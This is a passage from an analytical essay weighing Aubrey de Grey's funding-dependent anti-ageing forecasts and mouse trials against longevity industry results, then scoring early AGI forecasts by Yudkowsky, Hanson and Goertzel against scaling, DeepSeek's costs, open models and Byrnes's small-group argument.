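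De Grey (2005), in *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*, replied that the 28 signatories had confused science with engineering. He argued that, just as no single part of a car moves when you pour petrol on it, repairing one kind of damage might not help a mouse, because the other six kinds would still kill it at the usual age. He also said that none of the 28 had come to his recent conference, while many people who had refused to sign their article had. He considered the advice about grants empty because reviewers fund ideas that the mainstream already thinks likely to work.

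The car comparison is logically fair, but it makes the plan very hard to refute. If no repair needs to work alone, a sceptic has to wait until somebody has developed and combined all seven. That takes money, which funders are reluctant to give without evidence.

The magazine Technology Review and a charity co-founded by de Grey offered $20,000 to any biologist who could show that SENS was too wrong to deserve serious debate. Live Science reported in 2006 that five teams entered the contest and three met its terms. The five judges, who included the genome scientist Craig Venter, decided that nobody had won. Venter wrote that the leading critics had not shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion and that its supporters had not made a compelling case for it, according to Fight Aging!'s *On the SENS Challenge Result*. The magazine's editor gave his half of the money to those critics anyway. In *Preston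 Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep (2006) complained that the judges were not experts on ageing. The contest was an easy test for de Grey, because an idea can deserve debate and still have almost no chance of working.

Warner later wrote a calmer critique, concluding that SENS was too unlikely to succeed to be worth pursuing. De Grey (2006) welcomed the change of tone in his reply, *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try*. By then they disagreed about odds and costs, which a modest experiment could have helped to settle.

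Mainstream researchers have since moved somewhat closer to his views. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) compares his list with the "hallmarks of aging", the classification most researchers now use, and describes both as responses to evidence that ageing has many connected causes. Researchers can agree with him about the causes without accepting his timetable.

### Forecasts that depend on money

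De Grey has always made his forecasts conditional on adequate funding. His first goal is a result in mice striking enough to change public opinion. The LEV Foundation now defines this "robust mouse rejuvenation" as adding at least 12 months to both the average and the maximum lifespan of mice that normally live about 30 months, with treatment starting only at 18 months of age. Such a treatment would double the time the mice have left when it begins.

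| When he made the forecast | Rejuvenated mice | Human treatments |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Perhaps by 2015 | Even chance of first treatments by about 2030 |
| About 2020 | Even chance by about 2025 | Even chance of escape velocity by about 2037 |
| 2024–25 | By early 2028 | First treatments between 2036 and 2039 |

The last row combines forecasts from two interviews. The human forecast comes from Fight Aging!'s *Optimism on the Timeline for Extending Human Lifespans by 20 Years* (2024), and the mouse forecast comes from Ottsjö's *Aubrey de Grey* (2025). The Lifeboat Foundation's *Aubrey de Grey — The BIG 2025 Interview* says that the mouse date also depends on money.

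De Grey said the SENS Research Foundation, which he helped to start in 2009, needed $50 million to $100 million a year. It spent a total of about $32 million in its first ten years, 3% to 6% of what he wanted for that period. About $13 million came from de Grey's own inheritance. When the investor Peter Thiel gave a seven-figure sum in 2006, de Grey expected other billionaires to follow, but he later admitted he had been much too optimistic. Cryptocurrency donors gave the foundation more than $20 million in 2021, but de Grey left that year and had to start raising money again for the LEV Foundation.

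A forecast that depends on funding can be proved wrong only if the money arrives and the result doesn't, so the missed date of 2015 doesn't refute this one. Even with the money, a single miss wouldn't refute a forecast that gave a 50% chance of success. Nobody can check de Grey's claim that, with funding on the scale of Calico, Google's ageing company, he would have had at least an 80% chance of rejuvenating mice by about 2020.

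But his forecast is testable, because he also estimated that ten times as much money would make his research two to three times as fast. If so, ten years of well-funded work should take 20 to 30 years on a small budget, which gives an even chance of rejuvenated mice between 2025 and 2035 whether or not donors come forward. If nobody has managed it by the late 2030s, lack of money can't explain the whole delay. The same calculation moves his original human forecast from 2030 to between 2055 and 2080. His much earlier current dates assume that success in mice will bring in the money, so they are partly forecasts of how politicians and investors will react.

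A forecaster can avoid much of this difficulty by saying beforehand how much money is enough and whose spending counts. De Grey specified an amount for his own charity. But universities and companies have spent far more than that on stem cells and on drugs that kill senescent cells, both on his list. If their spending counts, the condition was partly met, and the forecasts look worse.

### Where three discoveries came from

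While de Grey was raising money, other scientists made three of the field's most important discoveries.

In 2006 Kazutoshi Takahashi and Shinya Yamanaka, of Kyoto University, reported that they could turn a mouse's skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells. They were not trying to reverse ageing. Max (2026) explains in *Are We on the Brink of Ending Aging?* that scientists needed stem cells for research and had trouble getting them from embryos. The pair picked 24 genes that seemed important in embryonic cells and used viruses to put them all into skin cells. A few of the cells changed. The pair then left out genes one at a time and found that four were enough. The paper had two authors, and Japanese public agencies funded the work.

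Here a small team found something most of the field had not expected, which fits the modest small-group claim fairly well. But its lead was short. In November 2007 Yamanaka's laboratory and a group in Wisconsin both reported doing the same with human cells, and the Wisconsin group used a partly different set of genes.

The second discovery came from a public institute, the NIA, whose Interventions Testing Program takes suggestions from outside researchers and gives the most promising compounds to mice at three American laboratories at once. The mice are genetically varied, so a result is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of one strain. In 2009 the programme reported on rapamycin, a drug first found in soil from Easter Island, which doctors already gave to transplant patients. The researchers had trouble making a stable version to mix into food, and by the time they succeeded the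 mice were 600 days old, roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. Treatment begun at that age still worked, and the age by which 90% of the mice had died rose by 14% in females and 9% in males.

This is awkward for de Grey in two ways. First, the drug slows ageing instead of repairing damage, yet it worked when started late, and he had thought such treatments would work poorly if started then. Second, public money had paid for a practical, goal-directed search. Two of the search's leaders, David Harrison and Richard Miller, had signed the 2005 attack on SENS.

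The third discovery fits his view better. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a non-profit American hospital group, gave mice an extra gene that made senescent cells destroy themselves when the mice received a certain drug. In 2011 they showed that this delayed cataracts and muscle loss in a fast-ageing strain but did not lengthen the animals' lives. In 2016 they reported that treating normal mice twice a week from the age of one year raised their median lifespan by about a quarter.

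Fight Aging!'s *Why the Lingering Pockets of Hostility Towards SENS Rejuvenation Research?* (2016) correctly points out that killing senescent cells had been part of SENS from the start. De Grey deserves credit for backing the idea early, but that doesn't show that the Mayo group needed him. Biologists had studied senescent cells since the 1960s, and Judith Campisi, one of the leading experts on them, was a co-author of *Time to talk SENS*. The result also counted against both sides of the 2005 argument. Critics could no longer say that no SENS repair had lengthened any animal's life, but de Grey had compared the repairs to parts of a car, which are no use separately, and one of them had now worked without the others.

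### A thousand mice

De Grey's LEV Foundation began its own test of combined treatments in 2023, using 1,000 mice about 19 months old. There were ten groups of each sex, with about 50 mice per group. The four treatments were rapamycin, stem cells from young donors, a drug to kill senescent cells, and a gene therapy to lengthen the ends of chromosomes. Some groups had one treatment, some had several and some had all four. Other mice had sham injections or no handling, to separate the effects of the treatments from the stress of receiving them.

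The last mouse in the trial died on 12 February 2025. LEV Foundation (2025) called the outcome a "qualified win". More mice survived into old age with all four treatments, but the oldest did not live radically longer, so the trial fell well short of robust rejuvenation. Among females, rapamycin alone did nearly as well as the full combination. Females given everything except rapamycin survived as well as the best groups for about a year, but their survival then fell until it was no better than that of untreated mice. Among males, the full combination did better than rapamycin alone for most of the trial.

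The foundation concludes that repair works but its effects wear off, and that its next trial should repeat the doses. It arrived at this explanation after seeing the results, though it may be right. With 50 mice in a group, chance could account for some of the difference between the sexes. The trial was also a poor test of killing senescent cells, because the drug probably broke down in the gut. The clearest benefit came from rapamycin, which came out of a public programme and the strategy de Grey had criticised for years. The foundation plans to give it to every treated group next time.

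The second trial will use 2,000 mice and test up to eight treatments, and the foundation estimates it will cost $5 million. The foundation first planned to start the trial in the second half of 2025, if it had the money. In December 2025 it was still running pilot studies and expected to begin the main phase around the middle of 2026, with significant results in 2028. It had also put off tests on stored tissue from the first trial because it lacked the $50,000 to $100,000 needed to begin them. The second trial is cheap, and few other people seem to want to run it.

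### Billionaires and prizes

Companies have had far more money. Max describes Altos Labs as probably the largest bioscience start-up ever. It started in 2022 with $3 billion, 600 times the cost of the LEV Foundation's next trial.

| Organisation | Money | Research so far | Human trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calico, founded 2013 | Up to $3.5 billion from Google's parent company and the drug maker AbbVie, as of 2021 | Long-lived naked mole-rats; how far people inherit their lifespan | A drug for the nerve disease ALS failed in 2025 |
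| Altos Labs, 2022 | $3 billion | How reprogramming affects aged and diseased tissue | None of reprogramming by mid-2026 |
| Retro Biosciences, 2022 | $180 million from Sam Altman | Redesigned versions of Yamanaka's factors, made with OpenAI | In 2025 it was preparing a first trial, of an Alzheimer's drug |
| Life Biosciences, 2017 | Well over $100 million | Restored vision in mice; tests in monkeys | First trial of partial reprogramming, from April 2026 |
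| LEV Foundation, 2022 | Seeking $5 million for its next trial | The 1,000-mouse trial | None |
| XPRIZE Healthspan, 2023 | $101 million for prizes and running costs | Depends on the competing teams | Finalists must test their treatments on people |

The companies are mostly interested in partial reprogramming. Yamanaka's four genes produce proteins that switch other genes on and off, and they can return a cell to an embryonic state. In a living animal, cells that lose their specialised identity in this way may die or form tumours. In 2016 Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte's group at the Salk Institute, a non-profit laboratory in California, switched the genes on only in short bursts in mice with a premature-ageing disease, and the mice lived 30% longer. Izpisua Belmonte now works for Altos.

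Life Biosciences was the first company to try the method in people, though it was not the richest company working on it. In April 2026 a doctor injected its treatment, ER-100, into the eye of a man in his seventies with advanced glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve. ER-100 carries three of the four genes and came from David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard, which licensed it to the company. Life Biosciences plans to treat 12 glaucoma patients, once each, in a study that may last five years and is mainly meant to test whether the injection is safe. Success would show that the treatment can repair an optic nerve, but not that it can make a whole person younger. Another start-up, NewLimit, hopes to test a reprogramming treatment for the liver in 2027.

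The billions invested so far have produced a good deal of biological research but no treatment for ageing. Apart from Calico, the companies are young, and drugs take a long time to develop. But Contrary Research (2026) notes that several earlier waves of enthusiasm, each for a different technology, ended in clinical disappointment. Belmonte himself told Max that reversing any of the hallmarks of ageing might take another 30 years. Outsiders will also find it hard to judge progress, because private laboratories have little obligation to reveal their results.

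Charities have also tried to attract researchers with prizes. By 2006 the charity that de Grey co-founded was offering $3.5 million for slowing or reversing ageing in mice. XPRIZE Healthspan has a harder target, requiring a team to restore muscle, brain and immune function in older people by the equivalent of at least ten years by 2030, with treatment lasting no more than a year. The main award rises from $61 million for ten years to $81 million for twenty. In 2025 the organisers gave 40 teams $250,000 each, which would help a small group to plan a trial but would not pay for a sizeable one.

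### Why a cheap idea needs an expensive trial

Takahashi and Yamanaka could test their idea on cells in dishes. Before injecting a version of it into people, a company has to make the product to medical standards and test its safety in animals. It then has to follow patients for years to check for cancer. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials never reach the market, so investors must also pay for the failures. American regulators approve drugs for particular diseases and have no established route for a drug against ageing itself. Life Biosciences therefore began with glaucoma, and Sinclair chose the eye because it is a small, enclosed space.

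The Mayo researchers' mouse experiments on killing senescent cells helped to launch Unity Biotechnology, which raised more than $200 million. In 2020 the company reported that its first drug did no better than a placebo in a trial of 183 people with painful knees. A later drug for eye disease also disappointed, and in 2025 the company decided to close. The mouse results may still be right, because Unity tested particular drugs on particular diseases and never tested whether people would live longer.

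By a rough calculation, such a test would have to follow some 7,000 people for five years. This assumes that the participants are around 70, that 2% of them would die each year without the drug, and that the drug cuts that risk by a fifth. The risk of death doubles about every eight years of age, so a cut of that size is like making them two or three years younger. Researchers would need to record about 630 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. At an assumed $5,000 per person per year, the trial would cost $175 million, even if the drug were free. By comparison, the LEV Foundation's next trial will cost about $2,500 per mouse and follow the animals until they die.

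The best-known plan for an ageing trial in people is smaller but has still had trouble finding a sponsor. Its organisers want to give metformin, a cheap diabetes drug, to about 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 and see whether it delays several diseases of old age at once. They estimated the cost at tens of millions of dollars. No company could earn that back because the drug's patent has expired, so this is the case that best supports de Grey's argument for philanthropy. The organisers first discussed the plan with regulators in 2015, and ten years later they had still not raised enough money.

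A more powerful treatment would be cheaper to test. If it halved the risk of death, a five-year trial would need only about 900 people and 65 deaths. An effect as large as de Grey hopes for should show up in a fairly small trial, so he is right that the cost of proof depends on how ambitious the treatment is. But low mortality over five years would not prove that the treatment had added twenty years to people's lives. Fight Aging!, which supports his programme, expects that nobody will know how a new combination of treatments affects human lifespan for at least ten to twenty years.

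The same delay applies to Kurzweil's forecast that by 2029 people will reach "escape velocity", when medicine adds a year of life expectancy for every year they live. S. Jay Olshansky, a public-health researcher who studies lifespan, calls this idea "voodoo demography", according to the Ukrainian news outlet Channel 24. He and his colleagues found that gains in life expectancy mostly slowed between 1990 and 2019 in the countries where people live longest. Those figures come from a period without treatments for ageing, so they can't show that such treatments are impossible.

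## Artificial general intelligence: early forecasts and the record

It is too early to judge de Grey's dates, but AI has advanced fast enough for people to assess some old forecasts about who would build AGI. Yudkowsky thought a small project with the right insights could do it. Hanson expected it to take many contributors. Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term "AGI", believed he could build it with about thirty people and steady funding. All three made their forecasts years before the first LLMs.

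### How Hanson and Yudkowsky did

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, written in 2023, is the fullest attempt to score the two men's forecasts. It covers 700 pages of their debate and picks out predictions on which strong evidence had since emerged. It scores each one by whether events would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky. Hanson came out slightly ahead, though the author accepts that other readers could reasonably call it a tie or a clear win for Hanson. The table extends the comparison to 2026.

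| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | What has happened | Still undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets there | A small project could, with a few deep insights | Many contributors, with many small improvements | Large companies make the leading systems | Whether those systems count as AGI, and whether a small group could overtake them |
| Computing power | Matters much less than algorithms | Explains most recent successes | Training runs have grown enormously | Whether a far more frugal method exists |
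| Sharing | Improvements mostly stay with the project that made them | Designs converge and improvements spread | Nearly all leading systems use transformers | Whether growing secrecy will reverse this |
| Human knowledge | A good enough design could recreate it | AI needs a great deal of it | LLMs learn from a large share of what people have written | Whether later systems can do without it |
| Hand-written knowledge, as in Cyc | Nearly worthless | Promising | LLMs do far more without it | Very little |
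| AI or copies of human brains | AI first | Copies slightly more likely to come first | AI is far ahead | Very little |
| Self-improvement | One AI could pull away from the world in weeks or hours | The whole economy speeds up together | Neither | Almost everything |

Yudkowsky's worst forecast was about computing power. He estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human's. In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, an image-recognition network that easily beat its rivals. Writing their code for graphics chips let them train a much larger network than before in about a week. According to the 2023 essay, the computing power used for training doubled every six months over the next eight years.

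Yudkowsky later attributed this to the "cognitive limitations of the researchers", who had not found a method that needed less computing power, rather than to a basic fact about computer science. He may be right, since nobody has proved that a 2008 desktop couldn't run a human-level mind. But that only supports a claim about what is possible. His readers in 2008 would also have expected somebody to find such a method, or at least expected the methods that needed more computing power to fail, and so far neither has happened.

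The number of insights is harder to score because neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson had said what would count as one. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten, or even one or two, would take AI from below human level to above it. Sam Altman has said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes, which sounds closer to Hanson's view. But someone else could describe the same history as a few big ideas (attention, the transformer, training on nearly everything people have written) with a lot of engineering in between.

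They also argued about whether AI would need knowledge that people had already collected. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any human without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky claimed this as evidence for his side. Hanson replied that he had always expected narrow tools to make quick progress without such knowledge. The 2023 essay supports Hanson by saying that AI programs needed human examples to get started on two harder video games, StarCraft II and Dota 2. This is true of DeepMind's StarCraft program, but OpenAI's Dota program learned by playing against itself. LLMs are much better evidence for Hanson, because they are far more general than any game-playing program and learn mostly from human writing.

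### Why people score the debate differently

Some of the essay's readers would have awarded several of these points differently. They disagreed most sharply about whether AI systems can share what they have learned. Yudkowsky predicted that two AIs, even with the same design, would form different concepts, so their thoughts would be "written in a different language". The essay gives this point to Hanson because engineers routinely reuse parts of one network in another, and can sometimes merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers. A commenter answered that averaging works only for image generators, and that two language models can hardly exchange anything except by training on each other's output.

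However, training one model on another's output turned out to work very well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, most of them generated by its reasoning model R1, to train six smaller models designed by Alibaba and Meta. All six became much better at mathematics. The models didn't need to share an internal language because the examples were ordinary text.

Yudkowsky also thought that an improvement to one AI would be of little use to another, because each project had its own design. In the posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted, he listed these differences among the things that would let one competitor get far ahead. Designs have since converged on the transformer, so by his own reasoning leads should be smaller. But he also expected rivals to share less as they neared the goal, and that forecast has held up well. Google published the transformer in full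 in 2017, but OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4's size, design or training data when it released the model in 2023.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky was clearly more accurate about how soon AI would arrive and how general its designs would be, and Hanson about the importance of computing power, heavy investment and large projects that sell their products to the world. This seems about right, although the essay's author could not find a clear prediction of simple, general designs in the debate. Yudkowsky said years later that he had made one. The points credited to Hanson matter more to the dispute over institutions and small groups.

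In 2006 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, was asking on its website for money to build Yudkowsky's self-improving AI. It never built one, and later concentrated on theory and on warning people about the dangers. The world did not develop as Yudkowsky expected, since companies with huge computers got results that he thought would come from better ideas. But because his group never tested his plan, the record doesn't show that a well-funded version of it would have failed.

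The debate's main claim is also still unresolved. Yudkowsky expected the "foom" to take weeks or hours, and to leave one AI able to quickly produce technology that would take people decades. In 2026 AI systems write much of the code at the companies that develop them, which may be the beginning of such a process, but people still set the direction and the leading companies are still close together. If one system pulls away, it will very probably be running in a large company's data centre, so Yudkowsky could be right about the speed but wrong about the size of the project.

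### Goertzel's thirty-three people

Goertzel's forecasts are easier to assess because he gave dates and prices. According to Chace, in *Never work with children or animals … or humans*, Goertzel uses AGI to mean a machine that can draw conclusions well beyond its training data. He considers human-level ability a rather arbitrary yardstick, but he used it in his forecasts.

Goertzel's first attempt was the company Webmind, which had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. In 2001 the company announced that it would very probably go bankrupt. In the same notice, it said its AI Engine would show "true human-level intelligence" once complete, which it expected in mid-2002. Goertzel and some colleagues carried on as the Real AI Institute, which asked the public for $500,000 to support two scientists and twelve others for a year. It promised a "baby digital mind" by the end of March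 2002.

In 2006 he gave a talk called "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". Three years later, he told a conference that seven years were left, with the caveat that his forecast had been ten years "if we really tried" (The New Atlantis, 2009).

Goertzel (2010), in *what would it take to move rapidly*, explained what trying would cost. He had a design called CogPrime, which he had been refining since about 1996, and a free software project, OpenCog, in which to build it. The design combined logical reasoning, learning and several kinds of memory in one system. He wanted:

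- 10 AI programmers and 5 programmers to make the software run well across many machines
- 5 people for robots and 5 to build a virtual world in which the AI could learn
- 5 support staff, including two testers and a "Minister of Information" to look after the documents
- himself, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager

That makes 33 people. At $130,000 each they would cost $4.3 million a year, or about $5 million with computers and an office. Five years would cost $25 million, or as little as $10 million outside the United States. He expected the project to produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the abilities of a small child, which people could then teach. He thought it might take anywhere from three to eight years.

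| Date of forecast | Prediction | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Human-level AI Engine complete by mid-2002 | None stated | The company closed |
| 2001 | "Baby digital mind" by March 2002 | $500,000 | Did not appear |
| 2006 | Singularity by about 2016 | "If we really tried" | Did not happen |
| 2010 | AGI toddler in three to eight years | $10 million to $25 million | Did not appear |
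| 2011 | Full human-level AGI between 2019 and 2021, on OpenCog's roadmap | Adequate funding | OpenCog did not achieve it |
| 2026 | AGI by about 2029 | None stated | Open |

The last forecast comes from Shapira's interview *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, in which Goertzel gives a range around 2029, from 2027 to about 2032. He also told IT Brief UK (2026) that a breakthrough in 2026 was "possible, not probable".

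### Whether money was the problem

Goertzel attributes the missed dates to a lack of funding. He told Shapira in an interview that the human species had not really tried to build AGI until ChatGPT shocked the people who control the money, and that now it was trying. This is partly fair, since Goertzel never had 33 people working on CogPrime for five years, and in 2010 OpenCog had funding for only a handful of full-time staff. He estimated then that about 40% of his design existed as code, and his company had mostly chosen which parts to write based on what its paying projects needed.

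Goertzel did have more than 33 people at Webmind for up to three years, the time he optimistically estimated it would take to build a toddler-level AI. By 2010 he valued that work partly for teaching his team what not to do. He could argue that the design was immature at Webmind and ready later, but he had also been confident in it while he was there.

In December 2017, SingularityNET, a company Goertzel founded to run an online market for AI services, raised more money by selling digital tokens to the public. FinSMEs (2017) reported that the sale raised $36 million in under a minute, and that buyers had wanted to spend ten times as much. In *SingularityNET's Ben Goertzel has a grand vision for the future of AI*, a note on his website, he wrote that he had "finally gotten some significant funding behind my AGI visions". The sum was well over the $25 million he had asked for, even after inflation.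 This is not a clean test of what that funding could achieve, because the company had to build its market as well as do research. Still, more than eight years later, his team is developing Hyperon, OpenCog's successor, and has not announced a toddler-level AI.

The strongest evidence against his explanation is that other people with the same ambition got funding years before ChatGPT. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 with the stated aim of building general intelligence. By 2013 its program could learn to play old Atari games from the screen image, and in early 2014 Google bought the company, reportedly for more than $500 million. AlexNet's three inventors had used two gaming graphics cards, and Google bought their tiny company for $44 million in 2013.

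In 2010 Goertzel wrote that only an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration as startling as the first satellite, would persuade funders, and that he couldn't see how to produce one without the money. DeepMind and the AlexNet team solved that problem because a small neural network already does something impressive, and a larger one does it better. Goertzel's design could not attract investors this way because, as he put it, 40% of a brain does not give 40% of a brain's function. A correct design may show nothing until it is nearly finished, and until then an investor has no way to tell it from one that will never work.

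Goertzel's idea of how much money "really trying" would take has also grown. In 2010, when people asked him whether AGI would take a Manhattan Project, he replied with a budget for 33 staff. More recently, Chace reports, he has asked why AGI couldn't have money on the scale of the $4 trillion that he says the US government put into the economy after the 2008 financial crisis. If AGI needed that much, the forecast that 33 people could build the toddler was wrong, regardless of why the money never came.

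*OpenCog Hyperon* (2023) points instead to a lack of hardware and data. When OpenCog began, it says, researchers had too little of either for rapid experiments, so they made progress mostly by thinking about the nature of intelligence. Yet in 2010 Goertzel had said that his approach would work with the computers then available. If hardware was the obstacle, $25 million in 2010 would probably have produced a lot of good software but not a toddler-level AI.

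### How scaling made money decisive

Scaling means improving an AI system by giving it more parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), more training data and more compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train it. For a transformer, a simple formula gives the approximate compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × words of training data

Training data are counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

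In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that a model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as compute rises. Each tenfold increase cut their measure of error by only about 11%, but larger models also gained new abilities, as GPT-3 showed. The predictability mattered to investors as much as the improvement did. A company could train several small models, draw a line through the results, and predict roughly what a run costing a hundred times as much would achieve, which no one could have done for CogPrime.

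| System | Year | Training compute (operations) | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | About 5 × 10¹⁷ | 1/600,000 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 2 × 10²⁵ (outside estimate) | 70 times |
| Grok 4, from xAI | 2025 | About 5 × 10²⁶ (outside estimate) | 1,600 times |
| Three months in the largest AI data centre | 2026 | About 4 × 10²⁷ (rough calculation) | 12,000 times |

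Companies no longer publish such figures for their best models, so the last row shows only what one company could do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, named xAI's Colossus 2 the largest working AI data centre in September 2026, with about 946 megawatts of power. Assuming each chip and its share of the cooling use 1.9 kilowatts, this would run about 500,000 chips. If each chip did 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for ninety days, the total would be about 4 × 10²⁷ operations.

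Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, 77% more than in 2025. Not all of this is for AI, and much of the computing power will serve customers instead of training new models. Still, the total is 29,000 times the cost of Goertzel's five-year plan and more than twenty times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money.

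Money isn't enough by itself. In 2022 DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with about as much compute as one of its earlier models, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and the smaller model did better. Goertzel accepts that AGI needs a lot of computing power, but he told Shapira that "you can't implement dumb things at large scale and get smart systems". His example was Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, whose leaked source code ran to some 600,000 lines of conventional software, in addition to the language model. Somebody did have to write all that, but companies can hire people to do it.

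He thinks LLMs will be one useful component of an AGI but not its centre, partly because they stop learning once training ends. In *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, he adds that ten times the compute now brings only about a twofold improvement on tests. If so, two doublings would take a hundred times the compute and three a thousand. That is a good reason to look for another method, but until somebody finds one, small groups don't benefit, because fewer and fewer organisations can pay for the next step.

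His further claim, that reasoning over long tasks is improving slowly, fits the evidence badly. METR, which tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person and measures the longest tasks a system can complete with a 50% success rate. That length rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million covered

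In December 2024 DeepSeek published a model, V3, that performed about as well as the best American models of a few months earlier. DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.576 million. A month later the company released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and investors wondered whether the American companies were wasting their money. Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

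DeepSeek's figure of about $5.6 million covers only the training of V3, which used 2,048 Nvidia chips for a little under two months. DeepSeek multiplied the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It acknowledged in its report that this excludes earlier research and test runs. The figure also excludes salaries and the cost of buying the chips, which would be about $60 million at an assumed $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's total spending on servers was well over $1 billion, though DeepSeek has not confirmed this.

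V3 still saved compute, because it sends each token to a few specialised parts of the network and so uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. With 14.8 trillion tokens of training data, the formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using every parameter for each token would have taken 18 times as many. Meta's Llama 3.1, released the same year, needed about eleven times as many chip-hours as V3 and was no better on most tests. So good engineering can make up for a tenfold difference in spending, at least between two well-equipped companies.

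DeepSeek may not have beaten the general trend by much. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves roughly every eight months as researchers find better methods. V3 appeared 21 months after GPT-4, by which time the compute needed to match GPT-4 should have fallen about sixfold, and V3 used about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. V3 was a better model than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek did beat the trend somewhat, but by much less than the comparison between $5.6 million and GPT-4's $100 million suggests.

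DeepSeek was not a small group either. The V3 paper lists well over a hundred researchers and engineers, and the work was funded by High-Flyer, a Chinese investment fund that had been buying AI chips for years. DeepSeek did have the freedom that Yudkowsky thought researchers needed, since its founder also ran the fund and did not have to please outside investors.

### How far open models trail

DeepSeek publishes its models' parameters, so anyone can download and run them. If such open models kept up with the best private ones, the leading companies would gain very little by spending more. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

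In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a clear lead, with a score of 58 on an index that the testing company Artificial Analysis compiles from many tests. Xiaomi said its new open model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, scored 46.3, just ahead of two other Chinese open models at 45 and 44. VentureBeat gave DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, one of the company's lighter models, a score of 39.

A twelve-point gap is hard to convert into months. The leading private models had scored 53 early that month, so almost half of the gap had opened within about three weeks, with the release of Opus 5.5. The next good open model could close it just as quickly. The index also covers only models that outsiders can test, and OpenAI had by then built stronger ones it had not released.

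The best open models come from large or well-funded companies, not small groups. Xiaomi is one of the world's largest phone makers, and its competitors in open models have raised billions of dollars or belong to large companies. Their models show that an organisation with less money than Google can stay within months of the leaders by using published methods and adding its own improvements. Hanson expected roughly this in a field where ideas leak. It doesn't support the strong small-group claim, because these companies are building on work that richer ones did first and have not yet overtaken them.

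## Whether a new AI method could still come from a small group

The leading AI companies are ahead largely because their method works better the more they spend, so a small group's best hope is a method that doesn't depend on heavy spending. Steven Byrnes, the AI safety researcher who thinks intelligence has a simple core, expects a small group to find such a method and use it to build a superintelligence almost without warning. In 2025 he guessed that this was 5 to 25 years away. He hopes it takes longer, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe.

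His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* has four main premises:

1. The human brain uses a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet and that is far more powerful than today's AI methods.
2. LLMs don't use this method and will never reach superintelligence.
3. Training an AI with it would take about one gaming graphics processor.
4. Between 0 and 30 person-years of work would take the method from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence.

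A missing method could be enough for the modest small-group claim, but the strong one needs cheap training and quick development as well.

### The brain as proof of a better method

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. He thinks it starts out almost random and learns in much the same way everywhere, using about 100 million repeating units with roughly six layers of cells each. The genome has to hold the instructions for building a brain, so the cortex's learning method can't be very complicated. Yet people with this one design invented farming, science and computers. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories about what the layers do, but nobody has turned any of them into a program with practical uses.

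People learn from far fewer examples than AI systems do. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, an essay from June 2026, explains much of this difference without assuming that AI lacks some undiscovered method. People start with far more knowledge. In one experiment, researchers disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or a monster, and the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. The brain also has about 150 trillion connections, some 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, and larger networks generally need fewer examples.

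In *Human-like Neural Nets By Catapulting*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern makes a related proposal to train extremely large networks with unusually big adjustments after each example. If human-like networks depend mostly on size, the companies with the biggest computers should build them first.

Byrnes accepts that the explanation from size "hangs together", but he doesn't believe it, partly because the cortex's circuits look nothing like the layers of a transformer. He also points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 30 hours, while nobody can teach a general learning program to drive that quickly, even after giving it 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds. If they could, he says, they would have done so instead of building self-driving cars the hard way. The June essay's author agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing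 program could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. How quickly teenagers learn is good evidence that something is missing, but it doesn't show that the missing part is simple or cheap.

### The limits of language models

Byrnes argued in 2025 that LLMs get almost all their power from imitating human writing. He said this makes them capable quickly, but he expected them to struggle to go beyond what people already know. For example, he predicted that they will never found a company and build it up to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. He also expected them to remain research tools, like programming software or Google, and never become autonomous researchers.

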